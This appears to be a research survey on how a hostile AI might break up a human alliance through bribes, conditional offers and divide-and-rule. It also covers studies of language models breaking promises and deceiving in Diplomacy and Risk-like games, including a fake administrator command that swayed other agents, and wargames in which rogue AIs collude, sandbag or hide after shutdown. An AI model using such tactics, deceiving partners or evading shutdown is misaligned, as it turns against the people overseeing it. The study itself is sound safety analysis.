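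The AI can profit in the same way. If A and B have openly left, C's loyalty is worth only 1, so C will accept a much smaller bribe than they did. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, works out the best scheme of this kind for a large class of games. The scheme ranks the players and gives each a reason to accept once those ahead of it have accepted. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that such schemes can succeed when offers are public, but not when offers are private and a player who gets an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers. An AI that has bribed one ally may therefore want the others to know.

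The AI could do even better with conditional bribes. Suppose that any two of the three allies can hold out. The AI promises each ally just over 6 for leaving if at least one of the others stays loyal, and just over 1 if both others leave too. Leaving is then better for each ally whatever the others do, so all three leave and the AI pays only the smaller bribes, about 3 in total.

Segal shows that someone who can make each deal depend on the others' answers does best by threatening the worst possible outcome for anyone who refuses. An AI that cared about wealth as well as victory might then leave the alliance standing and charge each member almost 5 for not breaking it up. This would earn it about 15, which is better than winning if it values victory at less than 18. Such threats work less well on a large group, because if each answer has a small chance of getting lost, no single answer makes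 much difference when the group is big enough.

*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003) uses similar reasoning to explain how a ruler can rob nearly everyone and stay in power. His subjects could remove him if they cooperated, but he punishes whoever proposes it with a ruinous tax and gives the money to the others. Suppose that two groups earn 10 a year each and the ruler takes 4 from each. If the first group proposes a revolt, he takes all its income and gives it to the second. The second group then has 16 for the year, compared with the 10 it would have after a successful revolt, so it would refuse to join. The first group foresees this and doesn't propose a revolt, so the ruler never has to carry out his threat.

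The second group might refuse the money if it cared enough about the future, because removing the ruler would save it 4 every year. A single payment of 10 is too small if the group values next year's income at more than 60% of this year's. If the ruler can add another 10 from oil revenue or foreign aid, the threshold rises to 80%. Acemoglu and his co-authors conclude that this kind of rule is more likely when the ruler has outside money and his opponents are short-sighted. An AI with its own income would resemble the ruler with oil. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) shows in theory that repeated interaction may do little to deter a leader who shares the loot with some of the victims.

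However, a conqueror who wants tribute may not gain by setting his subjects against one another, according to a model by Brenton Kenkel described on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Subjects who spend their wealth on fighting have less to hand over. That would not discourage an AI that wanted only to win.

### Making an alliance harder to buy

Spare members make an alliance much more expensive to break, as long as the allies trust one another. If they expect one another to leave, spare members add very little:

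| Alliance | Total bribes if allies expect loyalty | Total bribes if allies expect desertion |
|---|---|---|
| **Three members, all needed** | 6 | 2 |
| **Three members, any two needed** | 12 | 3 |
| **Five members, any three needed** | 18 | 4 |

In the first row, the AI can cause a panic by making offers to only two allies, because each knows that the alliance will fall if the other leaves. A panic could not start if one ally were strong enough to hold out alone, because that ally would get 6 by staying whatever the others did, and the others would know it.

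A penalty for leaving helps against a panic only if someone can still collect it after the alliance has fallen. If a leaver has to pay a fine of 3, the cost of breaking the alliance in the second row rises from 12 to 18, and in a panic from 3 to 12. But if only the alliance can collect the fine, the cost in a panic stays at 3. An outside party could hold deposits instead, provided that it would survive an AI victory.

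The allies could also insist that the AI make the same offer to everyone. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies a ban on unequal offers and finds that its effect depends on whether each player becomes more or less eager to deal when others do. Allies become more eager to leave when others are leaving. If the alliance needs all three, an equal offer of just over 6 would attract all of them and cost the AI about 18 instead of 6. The ban would not help against a panic, because the AI then offers everyone just over 1 anyway. It also needs enforcing, since the AI has an incentive to make better offers in secret.

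Rewards for informers might expose the AI's offers to allies. In Cooter and Garoupa's *A Disruption Mechanism for Bribes* (2014), the state offers amnesty and a bounty to whichever party to a bribe first gets the other punished. If the bounty is larger than the bribe, a bribed official does better by confessing. An alliance could offer the same amnesty and bounty to a member that the AI has paid to betray the alliance later. The bounty won't help if the AI pays only after the ally has left, and allies might invent bribes to claim the bounty. Announcing a real bribe could also start the panic that the alliance fears.

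### Whether the allies can believe the AI

The analysis so far assumes that the AI always pays what it promises. An ally that expects the AI to turn on its partners after winning will demand a larger bribe. Suppose an ally would leave the alliance for 6 if it trusted the AI. If there is a 50% chance that the AI will take back the bribe, the ally will want more than 12, and at a 90% chance it will want more than 60. If the ally would also lose a further 10 when betrayed, it will want more than 22 even at a 50% chance. An AI with a reputation for treachery may therefore be unable to offer enough to win over any ally.

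The AI's offer is hardest to believe when the ally's departure would decide the war, because the AI would then no longer need to keep its word. If the AI has to buy two allies, it has a reason to treat the first well until the second leaves, but after that it needs neither. Paying in advance would reassure them, but an ally could take the payment and stay in the alliance. Conditional bribes also work only if the allies believe that the AI would pay the large sums if it had to.

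Distrust of the AI protects the alliance less in a panic. If a loyal ally still expects 1 after the alliance falls, an even chance of betrayal raises the total the AI must offer only from 3 to 6. If the AI would eventually treat loyal allies and deserters equally badly, an ally that thinks the alliance is lost may accept any offer it can enjoy before then.

### Rights and trade as an alternative to war

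Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask whether people could give a real AI a reason not to fight them at all. They consider AIs that plan strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and have some chance of winning a war against people but could not win it without risk. Under present law, such an AI would belong to a company that would gain by shutting it down or retraining it, and the government would back the company. The AI therefore has a reason to disempower people before they can act.

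Their model treats humans as one player and AIs as another. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. With the humans' payoff first:

| | AIs ignore humans | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore AIs** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening to punish the AI for bad behaviour doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

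Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help a little. People could still make an AI work for them, but would have to treat it better. In one version, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to satisfy both, because giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave people with less than 3,000. People also give something up by granting the right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it, especially if they feared it would soon be stronger than they were.

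Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

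A player deciding whether to attack already has its past gains, so it should compare 5,000 with only the trade still to come. If it values each exchange at a fraction δ of the one before, all future trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more exchanges, but at a δ of 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000. If each exchange were worth 300, δ would only need to exceed 0.94. Trade therefore has to be very valuable or very secure to prevent a war.

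Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even then, the game becomes a stag hunt in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a player should trade unless it thinks the other is more than about 83% likely to attack. If trade is worth only 5,100, a 10% chance that the other will attack is enough to make a player attack. They suggest that granting the rights would signal peaceful intentions.

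Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people, including a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But people who trade usually continue to need one another, and an AI might stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI could be better than people at everything and still hire them. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use the chips for something more valuable. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to take the energy and let people starve.

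Another objection is that AIs could use their wealth to become strong enough to win with little loss to themselves. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve or freely copy themselves, or to keep their activities private. They would also give AIs duties, such as disclosing how they use computing power, with heavy penalties that would deter an AI once it had something to lose. They argue that the rights are still worth the risk, because in their model war is otherwise almost certain. This argument is weaker if the starting point is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, which they accept is possible, because peace might then be possible without making the AI richer.

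The result also changes if only one side depends on the other. Suppose people need AIs so badly that attacking peaceful AIs is worth only 2,500 to them, while attacking peaceful people is still worth 5,000 to the AIs. The AIs will attack anyway, and people who foresee this will attack too.

### When a deal is better than an alliance

Humanity would not bargain as one player, and trade with the AI could divide it. If A would lose business worth 2 by joining an alliance against the AI, A would accept 4 instead of 6 to leave. Rights that make the AI less likely to attack could therefore also help it split those who might resist it.

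If the AI is only partly hostile, though, keeping the allies together for a war may be a mistake. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than that.

The allies need to check how an offer affects all of them. If the AI can be trusted and offers each of the three allies 7, they all do better than the 6 they would each get from the alliance. If it offers 7 only to A and the alliance collapses, A gains 1 but B and C lose 5 each. An AI may also be dangerous to B and C but a reliable partner to A. The three then have no common threat, and B and C would have to pay A to join them.

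Even allies who want a settlement have a reason to stay together. While the alliance holds, none of them needs to accept less than 6, but if each expects the others to make a separate peace, they may all settle for just over 1. A growing AI may also sign an agreement now and break it once it is strong enough to win, so the allies would have to keep paying for their defences after the deal.

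## How language models form and break alliances

Researchers can use payoffs to work out when an ally would gain by keeping a promise, but not whether it would keep one in practice. One way to find out is to have language models play the same negotiation hundreds of times and read every message. In most of these experiments, the players face only one another, with no outside player that can defeat them all. The results therefore reveal more about how models treat rivals and temporary partners than about how they would maintain an alliance against a hostile AI.

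The best-known early system was Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022. It learned from records of human games and reached human-level play at Diplomacy by combining a small language model with a separate program for planning moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a later analysis of 24 games between Cicero and people, concluded that Cicero won mainly through better strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Its victories are therefore weak evidence that people trusted it or that it made a good ally.

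### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Cicero needed special training, but Duffy and colleagues wanted any ordinary language model to be able to play, so they wrote software that describes the board in text, passes messages between players and collects their orders. Each model keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. In the main test, the model under study always played France against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. Players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and games ended by the game year 1925. Larger models generally scored higher, with OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 at the top.

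To measure reliability, the team examined eight games from each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages and sorted its promises into four types: defence (a pact not to attack, or a promise of protection), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), joint attack, and support for another player's unit. A second copy compared each promise with France's next orders to decide whether France had kept it. The table shows the share of promises that each model broke.

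| Model playing France | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| **Mistral Small** | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| **Qwen3** | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| **Kimi K2** | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Across all types of promises, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% and Kimi K2 broke 51%. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would limit them most and break those.

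The scoring allows a simpler explanation. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires one exact order. The list of possible orders that Duffy and colleagues gave the models left out support for other powers' units, so the models had to work out those orders themselves and often wrote invalid ones. An ally that tried to help and failed could therefore look the same as one that never meant to help. In a separate test, Mistral Small ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time. A player that passive will keep most promises of neutrality and break most promises to attack jointly, whatever it intends.

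Two other features of the method probably add to the count. GPT-4o's instructions listed phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements, and did not tell it to check whether the other player had accepted. The software also warned the models that they would not see the full negotiation when they wrote their orders, so a model could break a promise because its own summary had left the promise out. When the team checked 50 messages, three runs of GPT-4o agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Since all three runs used the same model, the check could not reveal mistakes they shared.

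The defence column is better evidence of betrayal, because breaking a pact not to attack takes a deliberate order. The models also differ most in that column, where Kimi K2 breaks its promises more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a war against a hostile AI, though, the reason for a broken promise may hardly matter at first. If A's support fails to arrive, B loses its position whether A lied, forgot or wrote the order wrongly. The reason matters later, when B decides whether to punish A or help it write better orders.

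### What the instructions ask for

The instructions may also have encouraged betrayal. They told each model to pursue world domination, expand aggressively and avoid passive moves. They treated anything less than 18 supply centres as failure, which gave a model no reason to value a shared draw. In the formula for what helping is worth, this sets s, the value of a rival's success, to 0. After each negotiation, the model also had to record what it had agreed to and whether it intended to comply, which presented breaking an agreement as a normal option.

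Duffy and colleagues showed that the wording of instructions changes tactics. More forceful instructions cut the share of Mistral Small's units that stayed put from 59% to 24%. But they did not compare promise-keeping under different instructions, so their figures cannot separate a model's own tendency to keep promises from the effect of the prompt.

Good relations may restrain some models even when they are playing to win. When players could send messages, o3 outscored Kimi K2 by only 0.65 points, with both scoring about 41, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Without messages, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points. o3 stayed on good terms with other powers even as it grew, and Duffy and colleagues suspect it was reluctant to take territory from them.

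### Private deals and secret goals

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how instructions affect promises. It used a simpler game, based on Risk, in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to achieve its goal wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On its turn, a player can start one private conversation of up to eight messages. The game does not enforce any deals players make. A player can also use its turn to place troops on another player's territory to help that player.

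The researchers used six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also recruited 40 students and faculty members for 82 games, each with one person against three models. Models then played from the same 82 starting positions without people, once with a mixture of all six and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the person's place. GPT-5.2 extracted the agreements from each conversation, and a program checked them against later moves. Vague assurances such as "I have your back" did not count as promises of troops, so this test is stricter than the one in Diplomacy.

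| | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games won** | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| **Negotiations that ended in a deal** | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| **Deals accepted without a counteroffer** | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| **Promises of troops given, per deal** | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| **Promises of troops received, per deal** | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| **Agreements kept** | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

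The results of *Cooperate to Compete* do not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that people are significantly less reliable than the models. The gap between 65.4% and 70.2% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly more reliable than people. The paper's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes a narrower comparison, between only the top human players and the top model.

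People and models differed more clearly in what they gave away. People promised troops in about one in 16 deals, while the mixed models did so in more than one in three. People were also more willing to walk away from a negotiation, and they spoke to more of their opponents. The models' willingness to agree might help an alliance form quickly, but it would also make them easy to exploit.

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the most agreements but misled its partners more often than the mixed models did. After reading the models' private reasoning, GPT-5.2 judged Gemini deceptive in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the mixed models. The researchers had no record of people's private reasoning. An ally can make every move it agreed to while lying about its goals, so counting kept agreements would not detect this deception. The lie might do harm only after the common enemy is defeated.

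The researchers then changed one player's instructions and ran 162 games for each change:

| Change for one player | Games won | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 22.2% | 70.6% |
| **No negotiation** | 12.3% | Not applicable |
| **Keep returning to one partner** | 16.7% | 77.0% |
| **Propose deals that favour itself** | 30.9% | 63.9% |
| **Ask others for troops** | 30.9% | 69.6% |
| **Deceive when necessary** | 32.7% | 62.2% |

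The instruction to deceive raised the share of deceptive negotiations from 21% to 83% but lowered the share of agreements kept by only about eight percentage points. In this game, instructions changed what a model told its partners much more than whether it kept its agreements. A model that repeatedly returned to one partner was deceptive in only 7% of negotiations and kept more of its agreements. It also won less often, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

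The winning strategies worked against opponents with ordinary instructions. Only one player can win each game, so if all four had received the same advice, they could not all have won more often. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that later versions could penalise broken deals, for example by removing troops. DeepMind's programs became more honest when others punished breaches, but the other models would have to notice the deception before they could punish it.

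No player in this game can defeat the other three combined. When one player comes close to its goal, the others have a reason to unite against it, but secret goals and hidden territory make it hard to tell which player that is. Changing partners may also be useful only in games like this one. If it took every ally to stop a hostile AI, an ally that kept switching sides would risk its own survival.

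Some games require betrayal. John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950 so that nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. An article also titled *So Long Sucker* reports on 162 games that four models played in January 2026. A model that betrays an ally in this game may simply have understood the rules, so the betrayal is weak evidence of what the model would do when loyalty was the better strategy.

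### What a model learns from practice

Apart from Cicero, the models described so far had no special training for the games they played. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how practising Diplomacy changed a model called Qwen3. The model played 128 shortened games in each of 25 rounds, and the training reinforced behaviour that earned more than the average for similar games. It gained 1 point for each supply centre it took, lost 1 for each it gave up, and received smaller rewards, including 0.02 points for most messages. No reward depended on honesty or on what happened to an ally.

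The researchers had another model, Gemma 3, process the records of thousands of games to find patterns. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into simpler features, to see which behaviours became more common. Qwen3 increasingly built coalitions by describing a shared adversary in terms of "us" and "them". It also issued more ultimatums, proposed more formal non-aggression pacts and adopted the manner of an emperor.

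Qwen3, playing France, had no stake in its allies' success but learned to appeal to a common enemy, presumably because this helped it gain territory. Summaries of the games also describe a growing focus on attacking Germany, France's neighbour. Germany was in France's way but not necessarily a danger to everyone. A player that warns of a common threat may therefore just want help with a private war, and a hostile AI could use the same kind of warning to turn allies against one another.

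The evidence for these changes is uneven. In one test, 32 volunteers read pairs of short excerpts and guessed which came from later in training. Reading a description of coalition building raised their accuracy from 48% to 75%. But the researchers had picked the later excerpts because they showed the behaviour, and the earlier ones at random, so the test shows that people could recognise the pattern, not how much more common it had become. An AI summary had also suggested that Qwen3 became more deceptive, but volunteers who read that description were right only 25% of the time, so the test did not support it.

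The team also put ten behaviours, including coalition building, into the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.2 to 43.65. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006, but that matches 20 games per condition, and the experiment had only ten. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the correct value is about 0.06, which makes chance a more plausible explanation than the reported value suggests. The result also doesn't show whether appeals to a shared enemy helped, because the instructions combined all ten behaviours.

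### Teams that nobody wants to leave

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports an experiment in which six agents sorted themselves into teams for answering questions, whereas players in Diplomacy arrange their alliances one conversation at a time. The agents ran on 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. In each round, each agent could move to another team if it preferred one. The teams counted as stable once no agent wanted to move, and as unstable if this had not happened after 30 rounds.

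When the researchers asked the agents only which team they preferred, 41.8% of trials ended in stable teams. A structured prompt that had the agents consider each team's skills, overlaps, likely performance and coordination costs raised the figure to 73.2%. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to consistency. Agents given the same choice again repeated their answer 86% of the time with the structured prompt, compared with 64% with the simple one. If stability depends on five close decisions, the chance that all five stay the same is 47% at the higher rate and 11% at the lower one. An alliance of such agents could therefore break up because its members choose inconsistently, even if none of them acts out of greed or fear.

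But purely self-interested agents would not have joined these teams. The paper's formula takes a team's best score in each skill, subtracts a coordination penalty that grows with team size, and splits the resulting value equally among the members. With the paper's scores, every agent would get at least 0.51 alone and less than 0.20 in any team. The paper counted a team as stable when its members said they wanted to stay, so the experiment did not test whether they would resist a real reward for leaving.

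Guo and colleagues' formula also doesn't account for an enemy. In the opening example, two rivals who fight the AI get nothing, but three defeat it, so the third member is worth more than either of the first two. In the formula, extra members soon subtract more than they add.

### The closest cases to a common threat

Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether an outside rival makes language models more cooperative. They grouped agents into teams for a tournament of prisoner's dilemmas and found that repeated play within a team, combined with competition between teams, substantially increased cooperation. Cooperation also increased in one-off encounters, where an agent has no future dealings with its partner to protect. This gives some support to the idea that a common enemy unites players, but a rival team is a milder enemy than one whose victory would be a loss for everyone.

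Some Diplomacy games come closer, because a player who is about to win threatens all the rest. In 2025 the media company Every ran public games with seven models at a time, drawn from a pool of 18. In one episode, according to an account on the audio service ElevenReader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looked likely to win as Germany. OpenAI's o3 led a coalition that stopped it, while secretly protecting Germany from elimination, and then won the game itself. o3's conduct resembles that of an ally who spares a hostile AI to use it against the others, although this is a single highlight from many games. According to the same account, Anthropic's Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat.

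Duffy and colleagues also studied whether a lone player could break up a hostile bloc. All six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey which method to use to win them over. Mistral Small played all six opponents. Three other models took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials for each method. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy rarely worked. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and sincere apologies also did better than reasoned argument. The most effective method was a fake administrator's command to obey, which succeeded 31% of the time.

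Success meant only that a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. The trials covered a single round of diplomacy, so they do not show whether the six would have stopped attacking. Turkey also held just four supply centres, which made it more a victim of the alliance than a threat to it. Still, a fake command is easier to use than a bribe, because the sender doesn't have to offer the ally anything. It could also undo the protection that spare members give an alliance, because a message that works on one ally may work on the others if they all run on the same model.

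A strong player may not even need to deceive its opponent. In another game, Kimi K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia and gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. Russia then moved on Ankara as well. When Turkey was nearly gone, Kimi K2 agreed to disband a unit in return for an "honourable exit", and volunteered information about Italy's plans. By contrast, when it played France against a weaker model's Italy, it extracted concessions and then invaded anyway. These are only two games, but a player that behaved this way would endanger its partners in an alliance against a hostile AI, because it would bully the weak ones and might help the enemy in return for almost nothing.

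A 2026 simulation was set among real AI developers, which face shared dangers. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each played the company that made it, competing for computing power, money and influence over three simulated years. Panels of language models scored the results. The companies could always message one another, and runs in which they did ended with higher scores for shared prosperity. When the scoring gave more weight to resources, the companies concentrated on acquiring them. But the players always told the truth about their actions, so the simulation could not test whether a company would secretly break a promise to slow down. It also had no hostile AI, and its designers had not yet analysed the runs statistically.

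In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises, where both sides could suffer a catastrophe. They reasoned about what their opponents believed and signalled intentions they did not plan to follow. The shared danger of nuclear war did not make them honest, but each leader faced that danger from its opponent, and there was no third party to unite against.

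Mukobi and colleagues' test, in which a hidden attacker turned on players that had largely disarmed, is still closer to the problem of allying against a hostile AI. Researchers could run a similar test with newer models by adding a fifth player to O'Neill and colleagues' game. This player would be strong enough to beat any two of the others, and its victory would count as a loss for all four. Running the game with and without it would show whether a common threat makes the models keep more of their promises, and whether they go back to breaking them once the threat is gone.

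## What happened in exercises with a hostile AI

People have also acted out this problem in exercises where they play governments and companies, all threatened by an advanced AI. Players may try almost anything, so the referee, usually called a facilitator, has to judge many moves on the spot, sometimes by rolling dice.

In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017, dice largely settle whether the AI is dangerous. In exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, the AI's actions are part of a prepared story. In exercises run by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, a person plays the AI and can bribe or deceive the other players. Only the AI Futures exercises can therefore test whether an AI could split an alliance by bargaining with its members.

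### Racing to build the danger

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects. Teams commit to their choices before they see one another's, and they can keep some choices secret. The game is semi-cooperative because each team has its own victory conditions but all the teams can lose together.

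When a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, whether the AI is safe depends partly on a dice roll. Several teams often build one on the last turn, and each rolls separately. One unsafe AI is enough to make the game end badly, so a careful team can't protect itself from a careless rival. If three teams each had an 80% chance of building a safe AI, all three would succeed only 51% of the time.

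That gave the teams a strong reason to cooperate, but they seldom managed it. In the few games where they agreed to slow down or build the AI jointly, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it would comply or cheat. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. In most games, teams secretly used underhand tactics that they condemned in public. Companies also spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it or tried to get the governments to pay for it.

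In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to release the most advanced AI a chance to wait. No team delayed because of safety concerns. Pausing earlier, before anyone had such a system, often led to a better ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes almost always require coordination between players who have strong incentives to compete.

The teams also fought over what would happen after someone won. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, even when the leader had worked hard on safety. A government that expects the winner to control it has little to lose by attacking. The facilitators came to believe that success depended critically on a guarantee that each state would keep its autonomy, whoever built the AI first. But they could not say what would stop the winner from breaking that guarantee.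 At the least, each side would have to let the other inspect its most sensitive projects.

These findings are the facilitators' recollections. The facilitators filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games, and they had also designed the game, run it and helped write the paper. The game's design partly produced some of the results. For example, companies were made to race ahead unless governments acted early, so unsurprisingly governments usually fell behind. Asking teams in private whether they wanted to cheat may have encouraged them to do so, and a team that cheated on the last turn faced no later consequences.

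The game is also mainly about a race between developers. Its players want the AI that endangers them, and each hopes to be the one who builds it safely. Allies facing an already hostile AI would not have that temptation, but they might still disagree about how dangerous it was.

### Playing the AI

The AI Futures Project bases its exercises on *AI 2027*, its 2025 forecast of how AI could surpass people within a few years. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played a rogue AI in one of them. The other roles included the US president, the Chinese government, NATO, the leading AI company and the press. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which Adler's AI grew more capable. A dice roll decided its values. It would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose, but it was not evil.

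In *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out*, Goldman (2025) reports that other characters asked Adler's AI for advice about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. This gave the AI a chance to learn what each player feared and to influence what they did about it. In the opening example of three rivals, by contrast, everyone knew that the AI was an enemy.

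The organisers then surprised Adler by adding a second player as a rogue AI held by the Chinese government. Afterwards, he thought the biggest power struggle might be between AIs rather than between AIs and people. He also worried that AIs able to communicate with one another might collude. Two AIs that fought each other could each seek human partners, which might put rival governments on opposite sides. If the AIs colluded, the human alliance would need to be stronger than it would against any one of them alone.

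AIs can face a common threat of their own. In another AI Futures exercise, all the AIs had goals that their developers had not intended, yet they refused to build much more capable successors because they did not expect to be able to control them. Players can also mistake a friendly AI for an enemy and ally against it. In a third exercise, the AI was on people's side, but it horrified the Western players by announcing that it was deliberately underperforming, and they took it for an enemy. The person playing the AI later explained that the aim had been to ensure a smooth transition.

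Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one would probably have made better plans. A referee can make up for this by letting the AI succeed at things its player could not do or even describe, but the outcome then depends on what the referee thinks a superintelligence could do.

### Two attempts at a pause

One person took part in two AI Futures exercises with opposite results. In the first, the US government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it regarded both an AI catastrophe and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won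 easily.

The participant explained this by what each side could expect without a deal. The United States had more computing power and more international influence, so it could refuse a deal and probably win the race, accepting some risk that AI would take over. China expected to lose the race, so it would accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. In the first exercise, where the United States proposed the deal, China could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second, China asked for a pause but had nothing to offer that the United States wanted.

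As an invented example, suppose the future is worth 100 points. If the two countries race and AI does not take over, the United States gets 90 and China gets 10. If AI takes over, both get nothing. A pause removes that risk and leaves them 100 points to divide.

| | Chance of an AI takeover, as the US sees it | What the US expects from racing | Most it would leave China in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
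| **Worried United States** | 30% | 63 | 37 |
| **Unworried United States** | 5% | 85.5 | 14.5 |

China can expect no more than 10 points from the race, so a United States that is worried about AI can easily make it an acceptable offer. An unworried United States will leave China at most 14.5 points, which China would still accept if it cared only about its own points. But if China considers American dominance unacceptable and insists on at least 30, the two can't reach a deal, however much China fears AI.

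In this example, a deal depends much more on how dangerous the stronger country thinks AI is than on which country proposes the pause. The two exercises differed in both, so they can't show whether China would have failed if the American players had been just as worried.

The AI could also affect how worried they were. In the second exercise, it wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests didn't detect its desire for power because they were mainly designed to catch flagrant misconduct, which the AI avoided. When an AI seems safe, the stronger country thinks the danger is low and won't make a deal. The AIs also used every conflict between people to advance their own goals, since by then everyone important had AI advisers. The participant was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises.

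Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought that China could have played more boldly and pressed harder for a deal early on, though he agreed that its position was difficult and wanted to try the scenario again. The exercise began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time. In the example, China would get its 30 points only if the unworried United States expected less than 70 from racing. China could try to convince the United States that the danger was greater than it believed, or threaten to make racing worse for it. But such threats could lead to attacks like those that ended cooperation in Intelligence Rising.

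The organisers have a stake in the first result, because AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a similar plan, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger does not settle who will hold power afterwards. The plan would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. The first exercise avoided this problem by starting with an American government that already wanted a pause. It suggests that such a government could get an agreement, but it did not test whether a real American government would seek one.

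Even a successful alliance may act too late. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington, also based on *AI 2027*, in which the AI openly turned against people. The players agreed to shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers, but this took a few months. By then a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had also switched off every AI that might have helped them fight it. They did not play out the rest, but in a discussion at the end they largely agreed that the AI would probably find a way to regain power.

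### Officials facing a rogue AI

RAND's exercises involve more people with experience of government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants, including 17 current or former US officials, played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones and robots, killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

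In the first turn, how the players wanted to deal with China depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. They did not think they could respond forcefully to China and work with it at the same time.

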